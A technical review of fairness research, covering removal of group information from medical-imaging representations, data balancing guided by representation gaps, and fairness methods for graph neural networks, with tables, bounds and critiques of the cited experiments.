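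The results of Glocker and colleagues are strong evidence against the assumption for hidden layers, because they suggest that networks encode a great deal of information that doesn't help them predict labels. They trained one disease detector only on White patients, so differences between racial groups could not have helped it predict a label. A probe still recovered race from it as well as from the detector trained on everyone. Similarly, a detector trained only on men encoded enough information to tell men from women with an AUC above 0.90.

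The assumption is more plausible for a network's final score, which has little room for unused information. If it holds for the score but fails in the hidden layers, matching can erase a lot from $Z$ with little loss of predictive performance. This fits the chest X-ray experiments of Parikh and colleagues, in which within-outcome matching lowered the probe AUC for sex from 0.98 to about 0.6 and barely changed the AUC for diagnosis. But erasing information that the last layer does not use leaves every diagnosis unchanged, so a lower probe AUC does not in itself benefit patients.

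### Subgroup separability

How much a network can use group membership also depends on how clearly the image reveals it. Jones and Glocker call this subgroup separability and estimate it by training a classifier to predict the group from the images.

| Dataset | Type of image | Groups | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Retina | Sex | 0.64 |
| HAM10000 | Skin | Sex | 0.72 |
| HAM10000 | Skin | Age | 0.80 |
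| PAPILA | Retina | Age | 0.81 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | Skin type | 0.89 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | Age | 0.92 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | Age | 0.93 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | Race | 0.94 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | Race | 0.95 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | Sex | 0.98 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | Sex | 0.99 |

The law of total probability explains why separability matters:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x).$$

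The best prediction for an image is an average of the best predictions for each group, weighted by the chance that the image comes from that group. If the image reveals the group, one weight is close to 1 and the network can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image reveals nothing about the group, each group's weight is its share of the data, and the same weights apply to every image.

Suppose a quarter of the ill patients in group 1 have been wrongly labelled healthy, and 60% of patients in each group whose images show certain signs are ill. Among patients with these signs, 60% have a positive label in group 0 but only 45% in group 1. With a cut-off of 50%, a network that can distinguish the groups will miss the ill patients with these signs in group 1. If the network can't distinguish the groups and group 1 makes up a fifth of the data, all patients with these signs get a score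 of 57%, and the wrong labels do no harm in this case.

Jones and Glocker tested this by mislabelling a quarter of the ill patients in one group of each pair and evaluating the models on the original labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any pair with a separability below 0.9. Above that, it generally fell more for the mislabelled group as separability rose. Ordinary training is therefore most vulnerable to biased labels when groups are easy to tell apart, so removal could help most in those cases.

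### The experiment

The main experiment in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* used the same 11 pairs of dataset and attribute. The task was always to tell images with any disease from images with none. The researchers treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions, each time altering half of the ill patients in group 1:

- For a presentation disparity, they blurred the images.
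- For a prevalence disparity, they deleted the patients.
- For an annotation disparity, they changed the labels to healthy.

Group 1 was women, non-white patients, people aged 60 or over, or people with darker skin. The researchers compared ordinary training with an adversarial method for overall matching and with the within-outcome method of Zhao, Coston and colleagues. They did 660 training runs, one for each combination of four versions of the data, 11 pairs, three methods and five random seeds.

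When both training and test data were unaltered, overall matching never clearly improved accuracy in either group. Accuracy fell most in the pairs with the lowest separability. The theorem does not predict these losses. If the data were really unbiased, an ordinary network would have no group information to remove, so matching would change nothing. The researchers suggest that when the signs of group membership are faint, they are entangled with the signs of disease, so the adversary damages both.

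When the training data were biased and the test data were not, matching helped mainly if the researchers had blurred images and the groups were easy to tell apart. It then raised group 1's accuracy by a few percentage points. It gave little benefit if they had deleted patients or changed labels. When the groups were hard to tell apart, both lost accuracy, in some settings by more than ten percentage points.

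To test the role of separability, the researchers averaged over the three kinds of bias and computed Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every two of the 11 pairs. It is the share of comparisons in which the more separable pair benefited more from matching, minus the share in which it benefited less. For group 0, $\tau$ was 0.600 ($p = 0.0099$), as the more separable pair benefited more in 44 comparisons and less in 11. For group 1, $\tau$ was 0.564 ($p = 0.0165$). Within-outcome matching gave similar values, 0.673 and 0.600.

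The type of image could explain much of this association. All six pairs with a separability above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and none of the other five are. If matching works better on X-rays for some other reason, 30 of the 55 comparisons would favour the more separable pair anyway. Of the remaining 25 comparisons for group 0, 14 are in favour and 11 against, which is close to chance. The p-values are also calculated as if the 11 pairs were independent, though they come from only five datasets. An experiment that varied separability within one dataset would be more convincing.

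The base rates may explain why matching helped only with blurred images. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients in group 1 are ill. Deleting half of the ill patients leaves 20 ill among 80, and relabelling half of them as healthy leaves 20 labelled ill among 100. Both changes push the recorded base rate well below its true value, so overall matching has to make people with the same label look different across groups. Blurring the images of half the ill patients does not change the base rate, but only 20 of the 80 sharp images in group 1 then show disease. An ordinary network that recognises the group will therefore underestimate the risk for sharp images at test time. Matching hides the group, which pushes the network towards the correct rule it learns from group 0.

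The results of within-outcome matching count against this explanation. This method does not require equal base rates, so it should have worked despite the deleted patients, but its results followed the same trends. The matching may have been too weak to test the explanation properly, since its adversary had a weight of 0.05, compared with 1.0 for overall matching.

It is also unclear how much group information either method removed. The researchers chose settings at which the adversary did no better than guessing the larger group. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, a newly trained probe recovered group membership even when the adversary was at chance, and the medical imaging researchers report no such probe. Some of the failures could therefore have occurred because the methods did not match the groups.

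### Injected bias and real bias

A proper test of removal needs biased training data and unbiased test data from real patients. The researchers acknowledge that such data are hard to find, and that anyone who had an unbiased dataset could train on it and would not need removal. They therefore injected bias, which they accept probably doesn't capture the complexity of real bias.

The injected biases are unusually simple. The researchers picked the affected patients at random, whereas doctors who underdiagnose a group presumably miss mild cases more often than severe ones. A network trained on those doctors' labels would learn to miss mild signs in that group, an effect that random relabelling does not reproduce. Blurring is a poor stand-in for later diagnosis because it changes the whole image instead of the signs of disease. In group 1's training data, only ill patients' images are blurred,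 which gives the network a cue that no real disease would provide. Real datasets probably also have several biases at once.

The original data are also biased. In the CheXpert sample that Glocker and colleagues used, 41% of the scans from White patients showed pleural effusion, compared with 33% of those from Black patients. If some of the original labels are wrong for one group, a method that corrected those errors would lose accuracy on this test.

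Yang and colleagues' tests at other hospitals avoid injected bias, but those hospitals have their own biases. Yang and colleagues also measured the gap between groups, which adversarial training can shrink by making the model miss more patients in the group that was better off. Smaller gaps at new hospitals are therefore compatible with the other study's finding that removal seldom made diagnoses more accurate for anyone.

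## Predicting which groups need their own training data

A hospital can balance the training data, giving each group an equal share, instead of changing how a model represents patients. It can collect more images from the smaller group, repeat the ones it has, or discard some from the larger group. Data balancing is standard when a model does badly on a group that was scarce in training. Some studies found large improvements, but in others, which Alloula and colleagues cite, performance on images of women stayed the same or even fell as the share of women in the training data rose.

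*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found that balancing was also unreliable in intensive care. The researchers trained models on 1,000 records from the source they would test on and 1,000 from another source. Choosing the second source for having the largest share of a given group did not reliably improve performance on that group, possibly because another hospital's records differ in many ways besides the mix of patients.

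Resampling can also leave much of the representation gap in place. Suppose a hospital resamples its records so that half the women and half the men are ill. The base rates now match, but if the ill women are older than the ill men, their records still differ. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) shows that balancing can fail to produce a fair model and can interfere with a fairness penalty used alongside it. It recommends choosing a remedy based on the causal structure of the problem instead of balancing by default.

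A hospital rarely knows that causal structure. Alloula and colleagues propose a simpler guide, the representation gap measured in a model that has already had some training. If the model represents men's and women's scans similarly, a rule learned from men should work for women, and extra scans of women are no more useful than extra scans of men. If it represents them differently, the model needs examples from both to learn the rule.

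### The experiment

Alloula and colleagues used four tasks: classifying red or green digits as odd or even, finding pleural effusion in chest X-rays, finding malignant skin lesions, and spotting toxic comments. They pre-trained a network on a random part of each dataset, then continued training it on 11 mixes in which one group's share ran from 0% to 100%. The total number of examples stayed fixed, so adding examples from one group meant removing examples from the other. They ran each mix nine times, once for each combination of three pre-trained networks and three random splits of the data.

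They fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases) against the group's share of the data, then averaged the two groups' slopes. A slope of 0.10 means that balanced accuracy is about ten percentage points higher when all the examples come from the group than when none do.

A straight line is crude, since the first few hundred examples of a group probably help more than the last few hundred. *Representation Matters* (2021), an earlier study of how to divide training data among groups, used a power law instead:

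$$\text{loss} = a\,m^{-p} + b\,n^{-q} + c.$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples from the group, $n$ is the total number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each group. Fitting them requires training many models on different amounts of data. When Alloula and colleagues tried this fit on the X-rays, one coefficient came out at 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746, so they kept the straight line.

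The reported slopes range from 0, for age in the chest X-rays, to 0.14. The table shows the averages for some of the 25 attributes compared. The last column shows how much the loss (the error that training minimises) falls as a group's share rises from 0% to 100%.

| Data and groups | Positive labels in each group | Accuracy slope, whole network retrained | Accuracy slope, last layer retrained | Fall in loss, last layer retrained |
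|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, portable or fixed scanner | 35%, 11% | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| X-rays, side or frontal view | 16%, 26% | 0.034 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| X-rays, under or over 60 | 16%, 28% | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| X-rays, women or men | 20%, 25% | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Skin, source of the images | 23%, 13% | 0.129 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Skin, trunk or limbs | 16%, 17% | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
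| Skin, random split | 16%, 17% | −0.010 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Comments, sexual orientation not mentioned or mentioned | 11%, 26% | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Comments, before or after 2017 | 11%, 11% | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The large slopes all come from retraining the whole network. When only the last layer was retrained, which is the case the theorem covers, the largest accuracy slope was 0.020. Age in the X-rays also had a slope of 0.009 when the whole network was retrained, but that is too small to matter much in practice.

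### Three explanations that did not hold up

A small share of the pre-training data, low initial accuracy and very unbalanced labels did not consistently predict the slopes, although practitioners usually expect groups with any of these to need more data. X-rays that showed medical support devices made up less than a fifth of the pre-training data, yet the model gained almost nothing from seeing more of them. The model also barely improved on some of the groups where it had initially done worst.

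The clearest evidence comes from the coloured digits, which were grouped either by colour (red or green) or by range (below five, or five and above). Accuracy on either range dropped sharply as its share of the training data fell, while accuracy on either colour hardly changed. None of the three explanations predicts this difference, because under both groupings the two groups were equally common, had equal shares of odd and even numbers, and started with equal accuracy. Only the representation gap, which was larger between the ranges than between the colours, would have predicted it.

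The usual explanations had some success on real data, but none worked everywhere. Two of the three correlated significantly with sensitivity in the comments, and initial accuracy did so in the X-rays.

### The theorem

Suppose $Z$ is fixed and a hospital trains two last layers on different mixes of the same two groups. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the total variation distance between the groups among people with the same label. Write $\text{Acc}'_a$ and $\text{Acc}''_a$ for the accuracy of the two last layers in group $a$, and leave out the subscript for overall accuracy on the same test population. Alloula and colleagues prove that

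$$|\text{Acc}'_a - \text{Acc}''_a| \;\le\; 4\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|.$$

The theorem assumes that the two training sets differ in the mix of groups but not in the overall share of positive labels or in the share within each group. Both can hold only if the groups have the same base rate. Given that, and a test population with the same base rates, a short proof is enough:

1. Take everyone with a positive label. The people whom the first last layer classifies correctly are those whose $Z$ falls in a certain region. By the definition of total variation, the share of group $a$ in that region is within $\varepsilon$ of the share among all positives. The same goes for negatives.
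2. Both groups have the same proportion of positives, so averaging over the labels puts group $a$'s accuracy within $\varepsilon$ of overall accuracy.
3. The second last layer obeys the same limit. Moving from one to the other can therefore change group $a$'s accuracy by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the change in overall accuracy.

This gives a bound of $2\varepsilon$, whereas Alloula and colleagues get $4\varepsilon$ because they add the two labels' errors instead of averaging them. It also doesn't need their further assumption that both last layers are the best possible. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix can move a group's accuracy by at most 0.10. The two groups' accuracies differ by at most 0.05 under any mix.

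The mix therefore doesn't matter when the gap is small, but it may not matter when the gap is large either. Suppose one coordinate of $Z$ shows the disease in the same way for everybody, and another records which scanner took the image. The distance between scanners is 1, yet a last layer that uses only the first coordinate works equally well on both, even if all its training images came from one of them.

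In most of the experiments the limit was between 0 and 0.4, which is loose compared with measured changes of a few hundredths. For the skin lesions it was above 1 even for random groups, because the test set was small. None of these values is a guarantee, because they were calculated from distances averaged over separate coordinates.

### Correlations, and a rival explanation

The hypothesis that sensitivity rises with the gap goes further than the theorem. Alloula and colleagues report a significant correlation between sensitivity and the gap in each of the three real datasets. When they retrained the whole network or trained one from scratch, the coefficients ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. The skin data have only 5 attributes, the comments 6 and the X-rays 11, and even with 11 a correlation of 0.33 could easily arise by chance.

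Lesion location is a clear exception. The pre-trained network separated trunk lesions from limb lesions about as little as it separated random groups, but the accuracy slope was 0.082 when the whole network was fine-tuned.

Base rates could explain part of the correlation. Among comments that don't mention sexual orientation, 11% are toxic, compared with 26% of those that do. A model trained only on the first kind gives scores that are too low for the second, so its loss on them is higher even if $Z$ matches perfectly within each label. A rough calculation from the published figures, with only the last layer retrained, gives a correlation between the difference in base rates and the fall in loss of 0.81 for the X-rays, 0.79 for the skin lesions and 0.97 for the comments. The groups that differ most in $Z$, such as images from different scanners, often differ in base rates too, so this experiment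 can't fully separate their effects.

The theorem's assumption rules out differences in base rates, but Alloula and colleagues count only 10 of the 25 attributes as satisfying it. Those 10 seem to include whether a comment mentions race, although 26% of comments that mention race are toxic, compared with only 10% of the others. Of the remaining real attributes on the list, only lesion location, the exception, had a large slope.

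Base rates don't fully explain the results either, because some groups' AUCs also rose, and a uniform shift in scores can't change AUC. For sexual orientation, the AUC slope was 0.002 with only the last layer retrained, which suggests that the loss fell there mostly because the overall level of the scores changed. With the whole network retrained, the slope was 0.089, and for the source of the skin images it was 0.077. In those two instances, the model ranked a group's cases better after training on more of them. The results for the digits, which had equal base rates, also support the original hypothesis.

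### Shrinking the gap on purpose

If the gap between groups' representations makes a model sensitive to the mix of groups in its training data, shrinking the gap should reduce that sensitivity. To test this, Alloula and colleagues pre-trained the X-ray network with a penalty on the distance between the average representations of frontal and side views with the same label. They then varied the share of each view as before.

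In the revised version of the paper, the total variation distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, the accuracy slope from 0.010 to 0.000, and accuracy from 0.794 to 0.737. In an earlier version, the slope went from 0.016 to −0.007 and accuracy fell by more than 0.10.

The change is in the expected direction, but Alloula and colleagues rightly call the evidence preliminary. A distance of 0.87 is still close to the maximum, and the theorem allows almost any sensitivity at that level, so the theorem can't explain why the slope disappeared. The slope may instead have disappeared because the network became worse at finding disease and so benefited less from any particular images. A penalty that reduced accuracy as much without bringing the views closer together would test this, but they report no such control. They also tested only one attribute.

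### Two general-purpose X-ray models

The hypothesis is useful in practice for deciding what data to collect before paying for it. Alloula and colleagues tried this with CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two large models each trained on over a million images. They describe both as vision-language models, although RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 learned from images alone. They ran chest X-rays through each model, measured the distances between groups in the resulting representations, and then trained a single classification layer on 16,000 of those representations.

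The largest distances were between types of image, followed by age, sex and ethnicity groups. Age and sex groups were further apart than in the network trained only to find effusion, probably because a general-purpose model keeps more kinds of information. Alloula and colleagues correctly predicted that balancing the training data would matter most for the type of image. Compared with training on one type alone, an even mix of views or of scanning procedures raised the average accuracy of the groups by over 0.02 in CheXagent and over 0.03 in the other model. Balancing by sex or race had little effect. Across all attributes, the correlations between distance and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

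This result is useful on a limited budget because measuring distances takes one pass through the model, whereas fitting a power law takes many training runs. A hospital would probably see smaller gains, though, because few hospitals would train on frontal views alone, and moving from a 65% share to an even one changes much less. The scanner groups also have very different base rates, so the earlier doubt applies here too.

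### From sensitivity to unfairness

Sensitivity to the training mix and unfairness can each occur without the other. Digits below five and the other digits had a clear gap between them and were highly sensitive to the mix, but the pre-trained network was equally accurate on both groups. If one group's scans are blurrier, the model may miss more disease in that group no matter how many of its scans are in the training data. A similar problem may explain the groups that started with poor accuracy and barely improved.

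The results suggest that a shortage of data is more likely to harm a group when there is a large gap between its representations and those of other groups, because less of what the model learns from the others carries over. Whether performance becomes unequal depends on how scarce the group's data are and whether the same rule works for everyone. The experiments measured accuracy and loss, so they have little bearing on demographic parity, which can fail by a wide margin even when accuracy is equal.

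The share of women or of non-white patients in the training data hardly affected the X-ray models' accuracy on those groups. If a hospital finds that such a model misses more disease in one of them, the cause is more likely to be the labels, the images or the choice of cut-off than the number of scans, and balancing the training data would help little. Alloula and colleagues caution that this applies only to the groups they compared. "Non-white" covers many populations, and one of them could still need its own data.

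## Social and credit networks: how averaging over neighbours separates groups

A graph neural network makes predictions about people partly from their connections, such as friendships on a social network or links between borrowers with similar payment histories. It starts with a list of numbers for each person, called a representation, computed from that person's own features. In a process called message passing, it then replaces each representation with an average over the person and their connections, applies learned weights and an activation function, and repeats. After two rounds, a person's representation also depends on people two links away.

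Message passing improves predictions when connected people tend to have the same label. But people also tend to connect within their own group, so averaging over neighbours can make the groups easier to tell apart.

### A worked example

In the earlier example of the shifted pair, each person has one number, and the two groups have means of 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The network replaces each person's number with the average over ten people, including that person. Eight of the ten belong to the person's own group.

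- Group 0's mean rises to 0.2 and group 1's falls to 0.8, so the difference in means shrinks from 1 to 0.6.
- An average of ten independent values varies less than a single value, so the standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to about 0.32.
- The difference in means therefore grows from 1 standard deviation to 1.9, and the total variation distance rises from 0.38 to 0.66.

| People from own group, out of ten | Difference in means | Difference in standard deviations | Total variation distance |
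|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| 8, averaged twice | 0.36 | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.9 | 0.66 |

The row for averaging twice assumes that friends' other connections don't overlap. The last row shows that groups also separate when people connect mostly outside their own group, because averaging makes the two groups swap places. *Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes this point.

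Real friends resemble each other in ways unrelated to group, so averaging removes less of the variation. If every pair among the ten people had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation would fall only to 0.53 and the total variation distance would rise only to 0.43.

More generally, suppose people in group 0 take a share $c_0$ of their average from group 1, and people in group 1 take a share $c_1$ from group 0. If these neighbours are typical of their groups, averaging multiplies the size of the difference between the group means by $|1 - c_0 - c_1|$. The difference disappears when both groups average over the same mix of people, even if the mix is not half and half. For example, if group 0 is the majority and makes up nine-tenths of everybody's neighbours, then $c_0 = 0.1$ and $c_1 = 0.9$, so the factor is zero.

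*Equipping Federated Graph Neural Networks with Structure-Aware Group Fairness* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for linear graph neural networks in which representation and group are uncorrelated if there are as many links between groups as within them. This works for groups of equal size but can fail when sizes differ. Suppose a minority makes up a quarter of the network and everyone has the same number of links. For half of all links to cross between groups, every minority link must go to the majority, while only a third of the majority's links go to the minority. If each person's features are then replaced by the average of their neighbours' features, a third of the original difference in group means remains, in the opposite direction.

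### Whether connections make real models less fair

Li and colleagues trained models on one network and tested them on others. Four of the test networks are communities of defendants released on bail in the United States. The defendants are grouped by race, and the task is to decide who should get bail. The fifth, Pokec-n, is part of a Slovak social network. Its users are grouped by region, and the task is to predict a user's field of work.

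Each cell below gives accuracy, the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap, which here is the average of the differences for the two labels. Li and colleagues designed FatraGNN for networks that differ from the training network.

| Test network | Ignores connections | Averages over connections | FatraGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail 1 | 70.5%, 0.048, 0.075 | 72.9%, 0.046, 0.102 | 74.6%, 0.011, 0.024 |
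| Bail 2 | 64.3%, 0.084, 0.065 | 69.9%, 0.069, 0.087 | 70.5%, 0.002, 0.004 |
| Bail 3 | 60.8%, 0.098, 0.063 | 68.6%, 0.127, 0.142 | 71.7%, 0.050, 0.024 |
| Bail 4 | 63.1%, 0.045, 0.033 | 69.4%, 0.045, 0.087 | 72.6%, 0.025, 0.025 |
| Pokec-n | 52.7%, 0.049, 0.042 | 54.8%, 0.074, 0.064 | 62.0%, 0.013, 0.014 |

Averaging over connections raised both accuracy and the equalized odds gap on all five networks. The demographic parity gap rose clearly on only two.

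To isolate the effect of the links, Li and colleagues added and removed links in two of the bail networks, which changed the mix of people's connections but not their features or labels. For most models, the equalized odds gap was smallest when connections were about evenly split between the groups, and it grew as the split became less even in either direction. This is good evidence that network structure causes part of the disparity.

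Their theoretical explanation is weaker. Among people with label $y$, they find how far each member of group 1 is from the nearest member of group 0 in averaged features, and call the largest of these distances $\eta_y$. Their bound is

$$\Delta_{EO} \le L_1 L_2\, \frac{\eta_0 + \eta_1}{2},$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ limit how quickly the encoder and classifier can respond to a change in their inputs. They also show that, under their assumptions, $\eta_y$ increases with the difference in the groups' features and with how unevenly people's connections are split.

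The bound is wrong as stated, because the distance to the nearest person ignores how many people have those features. Suppose 90% of the repayers in group 1 have averaged features $A$ and 10% have $B$, while in group 0 the proportions are reversed. Every repayer has an exact counterpart in the other group, so the distance among repayers is zero. But a classifier that approves only $A$ has a true positive rate of 0.9 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 0, a difference of 0.8. The total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of averaged features among repayers is also 0.8, and this distance does bound the difference in true positive rates.

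Li and colleagues again use nearest distances to derive a limit on how much fairness can deteriorate on a new network, so this limit fails for the same reason. Measuring the shift in each group's representations by total variation, as in the earlier limit for new populations, avoids this problem.

FatraGNN is designed to keep such shifts small. It creates more biased versions of the training network by rewiring it and altering people's features. It then trains the encoder to give people with the same group and label similar representations in the original and altered networks, while an adversary is trained to predict their group. FatraGNN had the smallest equalized odds gap of the methods compared on all five test networks.

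Some of these averages are doubtful, however. On the second bail network, FatraGNN's demographic parity gap averages 0.0015 over five runs, with a reported spread of 0.0079. Five non-negative numbers with an average that small can't vary that much. Li and colleagues may have averaged signed differences. If so, gaps in opposite directions cancelled out, and the typical gap was larger than the reported average. The results for some of the competing methods have the same problem.

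### Following the difference through the layers

Kose and Shen (2023), in *FairGAT*, studied graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each connection instead of weighting them all equally. Their theorem bounds the difference between group means after a layer, $\delta_{l+1}$, using the difference before it, $\delta_l$:

$$\delta_{l+1} \le L\Big(\sigma_{\max}(W)\,\big|(R_0 + R_1)\alpha - 1\big|\,\delta_l + 2\sqrt{N}\,(\Delta_c + \Delta_z)\Big).$$

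$L$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, and $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. $R_a$ is the share of people in group $a$ who have at least one connection to the other group, and $\alpha$ is the total weight these people give to such connections. $N$ is the number of people. $\Delta_c$ is the largest deviation of any person from their group's mean before averaging, and $\Delta_z$ is the largest deviation after averaging.

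A similar inequality, without the averaging factor, covers the output layer:

$$\delta_{\text{out}} \le L\big(\sigma_{\max}(W)\,\delta_l + 2\sqrt{N}\,\Delta_z\big).$$

Applying the inequalities one after another carries the difference from the input features to the average predictions.

In the worked example, everyone has connections to the other group and gives them a weight of 0.2, so the averaging factor is $|2 \times 0.2 - 1| = 0.6$, as before. Because this factor never exceeds 1, the theorem implies that averaging alone never widens the difference in means. A smaller spread within groups also improves the theorem's bound, but in the example it made the groups easier to separate. A later layer with larger weights can restore the original difference in means while keeping the groups just as separable.

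The bound is also very loose for large networks. One of the Pokec networks has 67,796 users, which makes $2\sqrt{N}$ about 521. Unless the users of each group have nearly identical representations, the bound is far above the largest possible difference between two sets of predictions.

### Normalising groups and redirecting attention

An earlier method, from Kose and Shen (2022), in *FairNorm*, shifts and rescales each group separately. For a person in group $a$ with value $z$ in some coordinate, it computes

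$$\gamma_a\,\frac{z - \alpha_a m_a}{s_a} + \beta_a,$$

where $m_a$ and $s_a$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and training chooses $\alpha_a$, $\gamma_a$ and $\beta_a$. If $\alpha_a$ were 1 and the other two settings were the same for both groups, each coordinate would have the same mean and spread in both. Because training can choose different settings for each group, it can also put the differences back. The method therefore adds penalties on the distance between the normalised means and on the largest deviations from them.

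The penalties were necessary. On Pokec-z, with regions as the groups, normalisation alone reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.068 to 0.056, while the full method reduced it to 0.014 with no loss of accuracy. The improvements were much smaller on Pokec-n (0.017 to 0.013) and the bail data (0.089 to 0.085), and were no larger than the variation between runs.

FairGAT changes the attention weights instead. It sets the total weight on the other group to $1/(R_0 + R_1)$, which makes the averaging factor zero, or to a chosen maximum if that maximum is lower. It also limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector and multiplies the representations by a constant. A constant below 1 lowers the theoretical bound but does not make the groups harder to tell apart.

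The demographic parity gap fell from 0.036 to 0.026 on Pokec-z, from 0.023 to 0.007 on Pokec-n and from 0.081 to 0.074 on the bail data. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. When Kose and Shen left out the new attention weights but kept the other two steps, the gap on Pokec-z was 0.056, larger than with no fairness method. This suggests the weight on the other group matters, although results varied considerably across the five data splits.

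### FairProp

*FairProp*, published in October 2026, builds equal group means into the averaging itself. An ordinary network first computes a matrix $H^{(0)}$ from people's own features, with one row per person. The method then looks for the matrix $H$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\,\lVert H - H^{(0)}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\operatorname{tr}\!\big(H^\top (I - S) H\big)$$

among all matrices in which every group has the same mean. $S$ is the matrix that averages over connections. The first term keeps people close to their own features, and the second makes connected people similar. A small $\gamma$ gives more weight to connections, and the researchers usually set it to 0.1.

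Each layer of the network takes one step towards the solution:

1. It averages over connections and mixes some of the original features back in: $H \leftarrow (1-\gamma) S H + \gamma H^{(0)}$.
2. It subtracts the group's mean from each person's row and adds the overall mean.

Without the second operation, this is APPNP, a graph network from 2018. If the groups are the same size and have means of 0.2 and 0.8 after averaging, the second operation adds 0.3 to every value in the first group and subtracts 0.3 from every value in the second. The means therefore match exactly after every layer. The rest of the solution converges more slowly. With $\gamma = 0.1$, each layer is guaranteed to remove at least a tenth of the remaining distance to the optimum, so up to 35% could remain after the ten layers used in the experiments.

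A single correction at the end would also equalise the means, but it would move everyone in a group by the same amount. Correcting after every round moves people less if they have many connections to the other group. The researchers illustrate the difference on a simulated network of 280 people. They also object that a single correction moves a small minority much further than the majority, but this is a weak objection because decisions depend on where the groups stand relative to each other and to the cut-off, which training can adjust.

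The researchers tested the method on three tasks and averaged the results over 20 runs. Each cell in the table gives performance, then the gap between groups. For classification, these are accuracy and the demographic parity gap. For link prediction, they are AUC and the difference in average predicted probability between same-group and mixed pairs. For regression, they are the average error and the difference in average prediction.

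| Task and data | Groups | APPNP | FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: Credit, 30,000 clients | Age | 80.9%, 0.035 | 80.8%, 0.004 |
| Classification: Recidivism, 6,172 defendants | Race | 67.1%, 0.184 | 66.8%, 0.035 |
| Classification: Pokec-z, 67,796 users | Gender | 67.6%, 0.052 | 67.2%, 0.007 |
| Classification: Pokec-n, 66,569 users | Gender | 67.7%, 0.066 | 67.3%, 0.002 |
| Links: Cora, 2,708 papers | Topic | 0.908, 0.031 | 0.897, 0.003 |
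| Links: Citeseer, 3,327 papers | Topic | 0.885, 0.014 | 0.875, 0.002 |
| Links: Pubmed, 19,717 papers | Topic | 0.957, 0.081 | 0.942, 0.003 |
| Regression: German credit, 1,000 applicants | Gender | 0.404, 0.089 | 0.481, 0.000 |
| Regression: Pokec-z, profile completion | Gender | 0.199, 0.091 | 0.200, 0.000 |
| Regression: Pokec-n, profile completion | Gender | 0.199, 0.152 | 0.199, 0.000 |

These figures aren't comparable with those of Kose and Shen, who grouped Pokec users by region. The Recidivism data also seem to be different, since they include exactly as many people as COMPAS, and accuracy is near 67% rather than the 95% that Kose and Shen reached on the bail data.

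The researchers compared FairProp with 18 other methods across the three tasks. In classification, it had the smallest gap on every dataset, though it tied with one other method on Credit. FairGAT was more accurate on both Pokec networks, at 69.4% and 68.6%, but its gaps were about 0.02. In link prediction, a few methods had smaller gaps than FairProp but lower AUCs. The regression comparison is less informative because all but one of the other methods were designed for other tasks. One of them had an average error of 1.83 on Pokec-n, nine times that of APPNP, which suggests that its training failed.

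Performance suffered most on German credit, where the error rose by 19%. Allowing a small difference in means reduced the error from 0.481 to 0.448. On the other datasets, tolerances up to about 0.01 changed little, and larger ones mostly widened the gap without improving performance.

### Whether equal means were enough

The FairProp experiments measured gaps in predictions but not the full gap between representations. The researchers report neither a probe nor a distance between distributions on real data, so it is unknown how much group information remained after they equalised the means.

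Their theorem also depends on the spread within each group. For two-class predictions, it bounds the difference between the groups' average scores by

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{2}}\Big(\lVert W\rVert\,\delta + 2\max_k \sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(W C_k W^\top)}\Big),$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference between group means, $W$ holds the output layer's weights and $C_k$ is the covariance within group $k$. This improves on the FairGAT bound because it doesn't grow with the size of the network. But suppose the means are equal and each of the two class scores has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. With the usual output function, for which $L = 1/2$, the bound is then exactly 1, the largest difference possible.

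The bound also covers only average scores, while the classification results concern decisions. Decisions can differ widely between groups even when the average scores are close, so the small gaps in the table are an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

The researchers also tried shrinking the spread by adding a penalty in link prediction. The gap reached zero only when the penalty was so strong that all the papers' representations moved towards a single point, which made the AUC collapse.

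The classification and regression results are also weak evidence that a gap in hidden representations causes unfairness, because in these two tasks FairProp corrects the final class scores or the predicted number. Adding a different constant to each group's scores is much like giving each group its own cut-off, which Lohaus and colleagues warned may be unlawful. As with fair normalizing flows, the model must know everyone's group and can treat otherwise identical people differently. In regression, subtracting the group means automatically makes the gap zero if researchers measure it on the same people whose means the network equalised.

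Link prediction is a better test because the correction there applies to a representation of 64 numbers per paper. Equalising the means cut the gap by 86% to 96% and lowered the AUC by at most 0.015. The predicted probability of a link depends on the inner product of the two papers' representations. For randomly chosen pairs, the average inner product depends only on the group means, so equalising them removes most of the difference between same-group and mixed pairs. However, the groups are an arbitrary stand-in for a sensitive attribute, since papers are split by whether their topic has an odd or even number in the dataset.

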